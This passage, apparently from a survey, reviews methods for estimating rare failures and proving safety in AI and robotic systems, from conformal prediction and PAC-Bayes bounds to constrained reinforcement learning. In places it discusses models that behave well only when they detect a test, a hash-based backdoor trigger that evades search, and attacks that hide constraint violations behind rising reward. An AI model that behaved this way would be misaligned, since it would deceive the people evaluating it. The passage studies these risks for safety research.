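Retraining reliably protected programs against the attacks they had practised against. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker when it had enough search. But attacks that slightly changed the size and contents of the ring beat it again, although the variants look almost the same to people. The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round program 81% of the time at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.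 Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might still work. The bottleneck is finding those attacks, which took 18 times as much computing as the defence.

These win rates can't be converted into a failure rate for ordinary play. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting these weaknesses. Importance sampling would need the probability that an opponent tries the attack, which changes once the attack is published. An opponent can choose a move because KataGo handles it badly, whereas whether a floor is wet doesn't depend on how well the robot stops on it.

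### Estimating rates too small to observe

Language models pose a similar problem, since some users look for inputs that make them misbehave. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests methods for estimating how often a model would produce a given output on inputs from a precisely defined distribution. The models were small, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were text such as random strings of Spanish words. The output was a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured on 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

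One approach used importance sampling and searched for inputs that made the token more likely. Another recorded the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and split each record into two parts. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,000 records into more than 4 billion artificial ones. The second approach is accurate only if the two parts vary independently. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Both use information from inside the model, so neither is strictly a black-box method.

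Wu and Hilton also give an example in which any search must fail. SHA-256 is a function that scrambles an input into one of 2²⁵⁶ outputs, and nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. A search would find no such input, so the estimated probability of that output would be zero. Treating the output as random gives a sensible estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Someone could use such a function to hide a trigger in a model. A search would almost certainly miss the trigger, but the person who planted it could use it at any time.

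*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know. The method of recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

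Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in a billion can be split into nine stages that each have a probability of 1 in 10, which is common enough to measure. The method's estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. It also seriously underestimated some probabilities because the distribution it assumed for the activations did not fit their extremes. The best method depends on whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse.

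These experiments involve single tokens, but the failures that worry developers most may involve long plans. Wu and Hilton suggest that better methods could help with models that behave well only when they detect a test. Developers could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without finding an input that causes it.

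Jones and colleagues studied full-sized language models and extrapolated from ordinary queries. For each query, they measured the probability p of a harmful response, even if the model almost always refused, and then tracked how the highest p grew with the number of queries. They assumed that −log₁₀ p for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of 10⁻⁴ and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of 10⁻³, then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast for the highest p is then 10⁻²·²⁵, or about 0.6%, among 10,000 queries and about 2% among 100,000.

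In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, because some of the others missed by far more. Overall, 34% of the forecasts were too low. The forecasts rely on the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so a different sample can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues checked them for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a popular model may receive billions of queries.

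Extrapolation replaces an explicit probability model of the inputs with the assumptions that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that the trend continues beyond the sample. If the braking robot's stopping distance varied between 0.69 and 0.71 m in 1,000 dry runs, extrapolation would put the chance of exceeding 0.8 m close to zero. That estimate would not account for the 1.2 m stopping distance on a wet floor, which has a different cause from the variation in the dry runs.

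Jones and colleagues note that direct searches can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input. They did not test their forecasts against users who adapt their queries to the model, as the Go adversaries adapted to KataGo.

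## Statistical guarantees from sampled data

Extrapolation relies on a trend that may not continue. Several other statistical methods give guarantees from samples without assuming a trend or knowing any equations of motion. They do assume that recorded and future cases come from the same source.

### Ranking the next case among earlier ones

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers have recorded the braking robot's stopping distance in 99 runs and want a limit that the next run has at least a 95% chance of meeting. They proceed as follows:

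1. They choose a score that is higher for worse cases. Here it is the stopping distance. For a system that makes predictions, it could be the distance between the predicted and the actual result.
2. They compute the score for n calibration cases, which must not include any data used to train the system.
3. They sort the scores and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted chance of failure. For n = 99 and α = 0.05, this is the 95th smallest.
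4. They use that score as the limit for the next case.

The method works because the next run is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 runs. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which puts it at or below the limit. This argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the runs is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. The argument needs no model of the floor, the brakes or the AI. If the score measures prediction errors, a bad predictor makes the limit larger, but the guarantee still holds.

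Small values of α require a lot of data. The rank can't exceed n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1. A failure level of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. With exactly that many, the limit is the highest calibration score, and with fewer, it is infinite.

Even then, the 1 in 10,000 is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. If the scores vary continuously, there is a 37% chance (0.9999⁹⁹⁹⁹) that the limit from one set of 9,999 cases will fail more often than that. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 30,000 cases, the same number as under the rule of three.

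The coverage is also an average over conditions. If the engineers calibrate on 999 runs with α = 1%, their limit will almost certainly be close to 0.7 m, because at least ten of the runs would have to be on wet floors to raise it to 1.2 m. The robot meets this limit in 99.99% of runs, which is better than the guarantee requires, but exceeds it on every wet floor.

### Planning a path around pedestrians

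*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses conformal prediction to steer a robot past pedestrians. A neural network predicts each pedestrian's position at each future time step, and conformal prediction puts a circle around each predicted position. The planner looks for a path that keeps the robot at least a chosen safety distance outside every circle. The approach needs equations for the robot's motion, but no model of the pedestrians or of how the network works.

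A run is safe only if the pedestrians stay inside their circles at every step. To keep the total chance of failure below δ over T steps, Lindemann and colleagues allow each step a failure chance of δ/T. In their first simulation, δ was 5% and T was 20, so each step was allowed 0.25%. With 2,000 calibration runs, the radius of each circle was the fifth-largest error for that step. The pedestrians stayed inside the circles throughout 498 of 500 test runs. This is well above the required 95%, partly because several misses often occur in the same run, and adding up the chances for each step counts such runs more than once. Lowering δ to 1 in 10,000 would require at least 199,999 calibration runs.

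The second simulation put a car at an intersection with four pedestrians. In one of 100 runs, the car came closer to a pedestrian than the safety distance. One failure in 100 runs gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 4.7% on the failure rate, just inside the 5% limit. Strictly, the theorem does not cover these runs. The car planned for 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues computed the circles as if there were 30, because they had only 1,500 calibration runs. They also used the smallest radius for each prediction distance, and let the planner violate its constraints slightly because its equations did not quite match the simulated car.

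The theorem also assumes that the planner can find a safe path at every step. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) tested the controller again with three pedestrians. The circles contained 984 of 1,000 test trajectories, as intended. But in the paper's example, the planner judged the robot's destination safe at the start and unsafe two steps later, when no permitted path remained. A guarantee of this kind needs a fallback for when the planner finds no safe path. Stopping is one option, but it is safe only if people do not walk into the stationary robot.

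### Limiting a policy's average cost

Conformal prediction puts an upper bound on the error in a single future case. PAC-Bayes control (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") puts an upper bound on how badly a policy performs on average in new environments, such as rooms with different furniture. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapted the method from a theory about how well image classifiers and similar systems perform on new data.

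Before seeing any data, the engineers choose a probability distribution P₀ over policies. They then try policies in N training environments and choose a new distribution P that favours the ones that did well. Each time they use the robot, it draws a policy from P. If every run has a cost between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments,

average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in training + √{[KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / (2N)}

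The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P has moved from P₀. This term penalises policies that fit the training environments too closely, since a large move may reflect chance features of the sample. Majumdar and colleagues train the robot by minimising the whole right-hand side, then report a slightly tighter version of the bound.

The table lists their results and those from *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020), which started from human demonstrations. All the guarantees hold with 99% confidence.

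| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | New simulated environments | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding cylinders | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% | Not tested |
| Wheeled robot avoiding cylinders | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% | Not tested |
| Drone avoiding cylinders | 1,000 | 88.6% | Not reported | 18 of 20 |
| Arm grasping varied objects | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% | Not tested |
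| Arm grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Arm pushing boxes, easy version | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Arm pushing boxes, hard version | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |

The bounds held in every simulation, and with 10,000 environments the bound for the wheeled robot was close to its true success rate. The hardware results are harder to interpret. In the easy version of the box task, the arm succeeded 12, 13 and 14 times in three series of 15 attempts, so two of the series fell below the guaranteed 88.8%. The total of 39 successes is only one short of the 40 expected at that rate, so the shortfall could easily be due to chance, though Ren and colleagues suspect flaws in the real camera's depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms. The drone's 18 successes in 20 flights are also inconclusive, since they are compatible with a true success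 rate as low as 72%.

The policies for all these tasks were trained in simulation, so the theorem covers new simulated environments. Applying it to real ones requires an accurate simulator, so the guarantee again depends on a world model. Majumdar and colleagues point out that engineers could instead run the policies on the real machine, but only for tasks like grasping, where failures during training do little harm.

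PAC-Bayes bounds also need far more data when failures must be rare. Even if a robot never fails in training and P₀ was already so good that P equals it, the tighter version of the bound would need about 111,000 environments to show with 99% confidence that the average failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot could still fail every time in one rare kind of room.

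*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that typical reinforcement learning violates two assumptions of the basic theorem, bounded costs and independent data. For example, the steps within a run depend on one another. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this dependence by treating each environment, with everything that happens in it, as one data point. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't specify where the data should come from, so the guarantee's value depends on how the engineers collected the data.

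### Designs that satisfy every sampled case

Engineers often want a design that meets a requirement in every possible condition, but can check only some of them. In the scenario approach, they draw N conditions at random and find the best design that meets the requirement in all of those. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, give the standard theorem for convex problems, a class in which any local optimum is also the best solution overall. If the design has m adjustable numbers, then

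N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + m)

samples are enough to ensure, with confidence 1 − β, that the design violates the requirement in at most a fraction ε of conditions. The samples must be independent, but the engineers don't need to know the distribution they come from.

The simplest design for the braking robot has one adjustable number, the distance at which it starts to brake. The engineers choose the shortest distance that would have prevented a collision in every recorded run. In this case, the exact version of the theorem reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, the formula behind the rule of three. About 30,000 runs are then enough for 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1 in 10,000. A design with ten adjustable numbers can fit the sample more closely by accident, so it needs about 157,000 runs for the same guarantee. The required number of runs grows slowly as β shrinks, and reducing β from 5%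 to 1 in 10 billion for the ten-number design would take at most about 660,000 runs.

However, the violation rate can't reach zero with a finite sample. Samari and colleagues warn that the theorem cannot rule out rare but possibly critical violations, even when the system is deterministic.

### Barrier functions fitted to samples

A barrier function has to satisfy its conditions in every state, and an engineer can prove that it does with an equation of motion. Without the equation, the engineer can put the system in a chosen state, let it run for one time step and see where it ends up. This checks the conditions only in the sampled states, and the system might behave quite differently in the states between them.

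A Lipschitz constant makes it possible to rule out violations between samples. Let h(x) be zero or negative when state x satisfies the conditions, and let L be a Lipschitz constant for h. If every state lies within a distance ρ of a sample, then h at any state is at most Lρ higher than at the nearest sample. The conditions therefore hold everywhere if h is at or below −Lρ at every sample. When the system is deterministic and the samples form a grid, this is a hard guarantee, with no permitted failure rate and no confidence level.

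The drawback is that the number of samples needed grows rapidly with the number of state variables. Suppose each state variable runs from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the samples satisfy the conditions with a margin of 0.01. Every state must then be within 0.01 of a sample. A square grid needs about 5,000 points for two state variables, 100 million for four and 3.5 trillion for six, which is enough variables to describe the position and velocity of a drone.

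The number of random samples needed also grows roughly exponentially with the number of state variables. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives the margin needed to remove the violation rate ε as Lε^(1/n) for n state variables. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.01, ε has to be 1 in 10,000 for two variables and 1 in a trillion for six, and the number of samples grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

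The Lipschitz constant is hard to obtain for an unknown system. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) derives an upper bound for one family of barrier functions, but the bound depends on the function's coefficients, which can't be found without the bound. The paper also suggests estimating the constant by fitting a statistical distribution to the steepest slopes between pairs of samples. Such an estimate is reliable only for conditions like those sampled, so one based on tests of a braking robot on floors with good grip may be wrong for slippery floors.

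Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, avoid the need for a Lipschitz constant by accepting a weaker guarantee. They train a neural network to act as the barrier function on recorded trajectories, and keep track of the ones that shaped the result. If training on those few alone would have produced the same network, the others serve as tests that it passed. The fewer trajectories it needed, the lower the bound on the probability that it fails for a new one. The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of state variables, which avoids the exponential growth that makes a closely related earlier method hard to apply to larger systems. But a guarantee based on a Lipschitz constant can cover every state, whereas this one only bounds the probability of failure on a trajectory drawn from the same source.

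Knowing the system's structure can reduce the data needed much further while keeping the hard guarantee. If engineers know that a system is linear and their measurements contain no noise, a single recorded trajectory can be enough. It must have at least as many time steps as there are state variables and control inputs combined, and the inputs must vary enough to reveal how the system responds. With six state variables and three inputs, the minimum is nine time steps, compared with trillions of grid points. *Learning k-Inductive Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics Beyond Polynomials* (2024) extends the idea to nonlinear systems, but must assume an extensive dictionary of functions from which to build the equations of motion.

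Even knowing the direction of an effect helps. If less grip never shortens the braking robot's stopping distance, one accurate test on the slipperiest floor in the warehouse gives an upper limit for all the other floors. Samari and colleagues note that such order relations can sometimes replace a Lipschitz constant.

### When future data come from a different source

All guarantees based on random samples can fail if the source of the samples changes. One remedy is to assume a limit on the change. Majumdar and colleagues extended their theorem to any new source whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old one is at most B. In a test with larger obstacles, B was 0.0819. After training in 5,000 environments, the robot's guaranteed success rate was 80.3%, and its actual rate was about 91.8%.

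This is reasonable protection for a robot that already fails several per cent of the time, but weak protection against rare failures. With the same value of B, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could rise to about 1.9%, or 190 times as much, without violating the assumption. When daytime mopping raises the share of wet floors to 1 run in 20, the divergence is about 0.26, so the guarantee would not apply. The engineers also have to choose B before seeing the new conditions.

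Robust conformal prediction likewise widens its limits to cover every data source within a stated distance of the calibration data. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines it with generative priors, which use a model that produces artificial data. This data can make up for missing recordings, but the guarantee then requires a bound on how far it is from reality.

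A robot's own behaviour can also change the source of the data. Lindemann and colleagues assumed that their robot's movements would not affect how people walk, which is plausible only if it moves cautiously. Suppose engineers record pedestrians around a slow car and use the data to calculate smaller circles. The smaller circles let the car drive closer and faster, so the pedestrians react differently and the old recordings no longer apply. New recordings would lead to new circles, which would change the car's behaviour again.

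In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches. They calibrated circles that were supposed to contain the pedestrian's whole path in 90% of runs. When they calibrated only once, this share fell to nearly zero. When they recalibrated after each change of plan, it was still close to zero at first and recovered only once the plan had stopped changing much. These misses were not necessarily collisions, since a pedestrian can leave a circle by stepping safely away from the car. But the safety guarantee no longer held, because it relied on the circles containing the path.

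Their repair adds a margin to the radius before each change of plan. The margin is the size of the change multiplied by a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react to it. Since the new plan depends on the new radius, they also assume a limit on how much the plan changes when the radius does. The product of the two limits is κ. If the old radius is r and the latest recordings support a smaller radius q, the next radius is

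(q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others. The radius started at 8 m. The first recordings supported a radius of 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. After five changes of plan, it was about 1 m. The circles kept their 90% coverage throughout, as in the pedestrian simulation. This was an easy test, however, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour. No method caused a collision, even without the repair. The proof that the radius settles requires κ to be below 1/3, so it does not apply to this simulation.

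Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues thus replace the assumption that people ignore the robot with three others. First, the initial plan must already be safe, and they suggest using a very large radius to ensure this. Second, the engineers must be able to repeat each plan many times, as in the pedestrian simulation, which repeated each plan 1,000 times. Third, people's reactions must have a known Lipschitz constant, so that a small change in driving never causes a large change in walking. A pedestrian who waits at the kerb while a car approaches at 20 km/h, but runs across when it slows to 19, would violate this assumption.

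## Reinforcement learning with safety constraints

The simulated drone in Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' study changed its plan five times, with new recordings after each change. A reinforcement-learning system may change its policy thousands of times, and most of the early versions are poor. Constrained reinforcement learning makes safety part of training. Its standard methods need only a cost signal that registers harm when it occurs and the ability to keep trying. They don't use a model of the AI or of the world.

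### Reward, cost and a limit

The usual framework is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step t the system is in some state and takes an action, which earns a reward rₜ and incurs a cost cₜ. Apart from chance, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The aim is to find the policy that

maximises E[Σ γᵗrₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

Here d is the cost limit, E is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. Benchmarks often omit the discount and add up the costs of an episode.

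If the number of states is finite and engineers know every transition probability, linear programming finds the best policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) note in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Robotics problems rarely meet either condition, so learning algorithms use the runs they have tried to estimate the average reward and the average of the quantity being constrained.

The simplest algorithm subtracts the cost, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, from the reward. The right λ is hard to guess. When Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, the robot incurred huge costs with λ = 1 and never learned to earn any reward with λ = 5.

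A Lagrangian method adjusts λ during training. It improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and after each batch of runs it updates the penalty:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ − d))

where Ĵ is the average cost in the batch and α is a step size. Suppose d is 25, α is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. A batch with an average cost of 125 raises λ to 1, so each unit of cost now cancels a unit of reward. The penalty keeps growing while the cost is above 25 and shrinks once it falls below. PPO-Lagrangian, the best-known version, combines this rule with a popular learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

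The penalty rises only after the costs have risen. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method guarantees a policy within the limit only once training has converged. In their experiment, the four-legged robot kept roughly to its limit for about 350 iterations, but then it learned to run and its costs rose faster than λ.

### The theorem and the code

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to keep every policy along the way within the limit. At each update it considers only policies close to the current one, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ, and picks the most rewarding one whose predicted cost is at most d. The prediction comes from runs of the old policy, so it ignores the fact that the new policy will visit different states. The theorem bounds the resulting error:

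cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

If the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones, the expected future cost changes by an amount that depends on the starting state. The largest such change over all states is ε.

The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average cost stays within some margin of the limit, and that margin can be wide. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 1,400ε. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. For a limit of 25, the bound exceeds this maximum once ε reaches 0.054, so it no longer rules anything out. A single state in which the new policy acts much more dangerously than the old one is enough to make ε that large, even if the robot rarely visits that state.

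Solving the theorem's problem exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the code approximates it. It treats the reward and the cost as linear near the current policy and the divergence as quadratic, and estimates all three from a finite batch of runs. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. If no permitted step exists, it takes a step chosen only to reduce cost.

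Achiam and colleagues also added the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost as a safety margin. They estimated this probability with a model learned during training, so the nominally model-free method included a small world model. The margin made up for nearly all of the approximation error in their simulations, where CPO held the average cost close to the limit.

### What a limit on the average permits

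Suppose a policy causes an accident worth 1,000 units of cost in 1% of episodes and does no harm in the rest. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 per episode, which is below a limit of 25. The policy could cause the accident in 2.5% of episodes and still comply.

Assigning the accident a higher cost doesn't help in batches where the accident doesn't occur. If it costs a million units and happens in 1 episode out of 10,000, the expected cost is 100, which breaks the limit. But a batch of 30 episodes has only a 0.3% chance of including the accident. In all other batches the estimated cost is zero, so the algorithm makes no correction.

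Tail-risk constraints limit the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 10%, so good episodes cannot fully offset bad ones.

| Constraint | Highest permitted rate of 1,000-unit accidents, if nothing else goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Average cost of all episodes at most 25 | 2.5% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% at most 25 | 0.25% |
| Average cost of the worst 1% at most 25 | 0.025% |
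| Expected cost of zero in every state | None |

The stricter limits need more data. Out of 1,000 episodes, only ten belong to the worst 1%.

A constraint on every state removes the trade-off, since safe behaviour in one place can't offset harm in another. But the constraint must also exclude states from which harm is unavoidable, even if no harm has happened yet. A braking robot that is 0.6 m from an obstacle and moving at 2 m/s has not hit it and will not hit it in the next hundredth of a second, but the robot needs 0.7 m to stop, even on a dry floor. Identifying such states requires knowing how the robot moves, and a barrier function contains this knowledge.

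### From Safety Gym to CRAX

In November 2019, OpenAI released *Safety Gym*, a common set of tests intended to help researchers develop agents that stay safe even while they learn. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the first results in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps.

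Compared with unconstrained PPO, CPO kept 78% of the reward but removed only 41% of the cost above the limit. PPO-Lagrangian removed 97% of the excess but kept 24% of the reward. These results contradicted the earlier paper, although Achiam co-wrote both. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's poor results to approximation errors, and they had also left out the margin based on a learned model. On the four-legged robot, agents trained with the Lagrangian methods were safe mainly because they had learned to do almost nothing.

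The newest large comparison is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method trained for 500 million steps per run, usually over ten runs, again with a limit of 25.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks within the limit after training |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% |
| PPOCost | Fixed penalty | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Penalty that adapts to past violations | 96% |
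| FOCOPS | Small updates under a cost limit, much like CPO | 83% |
| PPO-PID | Adaptive penalty with less overshoot | 79% |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the cost is too high | 71% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 58% |
| Sauté | Lets the policy see how much of its budget is left | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost budget only once, with a cost of 25.3, and several of the other methods' misses were equally narrow. Sauté exceeded it by wider margins. It is designed to keep within budget with probability 1, a stronger property than the benchmark requires, but its average cost was 94 on the easiest navigation task.

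A robot may also stay within its safety limit only because it barely performs the task. At the hardest level of one task, a six-legged robot had to walk with four feet off the ground. The five methods that met the limit all earned a reward of 0.1 or less, whereas unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. Conversely, in *CAPSULE* (2026), a Lagrangian method earned more reward on a one-legged hopping robot because it broke the constraints more often than any competing method.

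These scores also provide little information about rare accidents. Tomilin and colleagues judged each final policy by its average cost over 128 episodes. If an accident happens in 1% of episodes, there is a 28% chance that it won't occur in any of the 128.

Violations were common during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured them for four of the methods at the easiest level. All four clearly exceeded the cost limit on two navigation tasks. On a task in which a humanoid had to run below a set speed, three exceeded the cost limit during training, but all four met it at the end. P3O's final cost on that task was 19.3, but its average excess over the whole of training was more than 25 units per episode, which adds up to more than 6 million units over 500 million steps. The methods stayed within the limit throughout training on only two tasks, and even unconstrained PPO ended within it on those.

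*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most algorithms oscillate around the constraint limit and have difficulty settling on a consistently safe policy. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026), a robot trained with constraints almost never exceeded its torque and speed limits on easy terrain. It broke most of its other limits less than 6% of the time, which may be acceptable for posture but would be alarming for collisions.

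### Policies at the edge of the limit

Training tends to produce policies with no safety margin. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that whenever more reward is available above the cost limit, the best permitted policy has a cost exactly equal to the limit. The CRAX results fit this pattern. On the easiest navigation task, five of the methods finished with costs between 24.8 and 25.2.

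For example, if late braking saves time, the braking robot may learn on dry floors to start braking at 0.71 m, 1 cm more than it needs. A sensor that reads 2 cm too high then causes a collision. A collision also occurs if a slight loss of grip lowers the braking rate from 4 to 3.8 m/s², because the stopping distance grows to almost 0.73 m.

Liu and colleagues also found an attack that is hard to notice. The attacker alters the robot's observations solely to raise its reward, so an operator who watched only the robot's performance would see an improvement. But if the reward rises above the highest that any policy within the cost limit can achieve, the robot must be exceeding that limit.

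Such attacks don't require access to the policy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports that an attacker who has only watched a controller behave normally and safely can sometimes find changes to its observations that make it unsafe. The tests included a physical mobile robot. Training the controller on altered observations protected it in only some cases.

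Evidence on changed dynamics is more limited. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes a simulated running robot whose joint friction changed after 200,000 steps. Policies that couldn't adapt struggled, but the test measured performance, not safety. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same kind of robot and limited its highest cost at any moment. Every method was safe in training. A policy trained under random disturbances also stayed safe when the dynamics changed afterwards, but the disturbance in that test was weaker than in training.

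### Learning what is unsafe by doing it

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) argue in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* that violations during training come from the lack of a model, rather than from a flaw that better algorithms will remove. Without a model, a system has to learn from its interactions which actions are unsafe, so it may violate safety in the early ones. Ray and colleagues similarly argue that standard model-free methods that keep no record of old experience have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

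CPO is only an apparent counterexample. Its theory covers every policy from the first update onwards, but it assumes a starting policy that already meets the limit, which is a form of prior knowledge. It also relies on the limit being above zero, so that the system can learn from the harm it is allowed to do.

When the cost limit is zero, as it would be for a catastrophic failure, an algorithm that starts from a safe policy gets no information about what causes failures until one occurs. Suppose a robot starts with a policy of braking at 1.5 m, which is safe on both wet and dry floors. Every run has a cost of zero, so the data contain no sign that later braking is dangerous. CPO's estimated cost gradient is zero, and a Lagrangian penalty that starts at zero stays there. Both algorithms therefore move towards later braking, which the reward favours. Braking below 1.2 m puts the robot at risk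 on wet floors, but it gets no warning before its first collision.

The argument shows only that violations may happen. A system can avoid some of them if it can infer from safe experience what nearby actions will do. SafeOpt and similar methods try to do this, but the inference requires an assumption, such as a known Lipschitz constant. Theorems about irreversible mistakes make the point more precise.

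Cheng and colleagues propose starting with a rough model, which can be as crude as a description of a robot that ignores friction. A statistical model learns how reality differs from this description and estimates its own uncertainty. A barrier function then corrects any action that might be unsafe within that uncertainty. If a suitable correction exists in every safe state, the system stays safe with probability 1 − δ. In simulations of a pendulum and of cars following one another, the system stayed safe throughout learning.

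The guarantee is only as good as the uncertainty estimates, which are least reliable at the beginning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses the same kind of statistical model and reports temporary violations early in training for this reason. Even so, a learned model in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cut the number of failures during training to a hundredth or less of what established methods produced. In tests on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that even approximate safety filters can sharply reduce violations.

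### Training in simulation

Letting the system make its mistakes where they do no harm largely answers Cheng and colleagues on harm during training. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) notes that agents often learn in a simulator or a laboratory before deployment. The 6 million units of excess cost in CRAX, for example, hurt nobody.

But the reply relies on the simulator as a world model, which leaves open how the policy will behave when it first runs outside the simulator. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* (2017) observed that research on moving policies between environments had mostly ignored this initial period, before the policy can adapt.

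Simulation can overstate how well an AI system will perform on a real robot. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five AI systems on a low-cost robot arm and in a careful digital copy of it, without changing their weights. The simulation overstated the success rate of all five, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *HANDFUL* (2026), nine grasping policies all did well in simulation, averaging a 94.7% success rate, but their results on the real robot varied widely.

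*SimRetract* (2026) tested a robot that takes over a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand. The table compares the full system with a version without a mask for the instrument. It also gives two results from *SimFoundry* (2026), where the simulation was far too pessimistic.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a retractor, full system | 94% | 90% |
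| Grasping a retractor, no instrument mask | 88% | 22% |
| Stacking dishes | 34% | 100% |
| Storing a marker | 4% | 48% |

Anyone who had only the simulated results for the retractor would have concluded that the mask hardly mattered.

Most of these systems learned from demonstrations instead of by reinforcement, and the figures measure success at a task, not safety, but the figures are still direct evidence about simulators. Some evidence also favours the simulators. Hickok found that the simulation ranked the five systems in the same order as the real arm did. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports correlations of at least 0.897 between simulated and real success rates.

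A good ranking helps engineers choose between policies, but a guarantee requires the failure rate itself. An error of 9 percentage points is 900 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two policies that succeed equally often can fail in different ways, some of them critical, so even matching success rates would not be enough for a guarantee.

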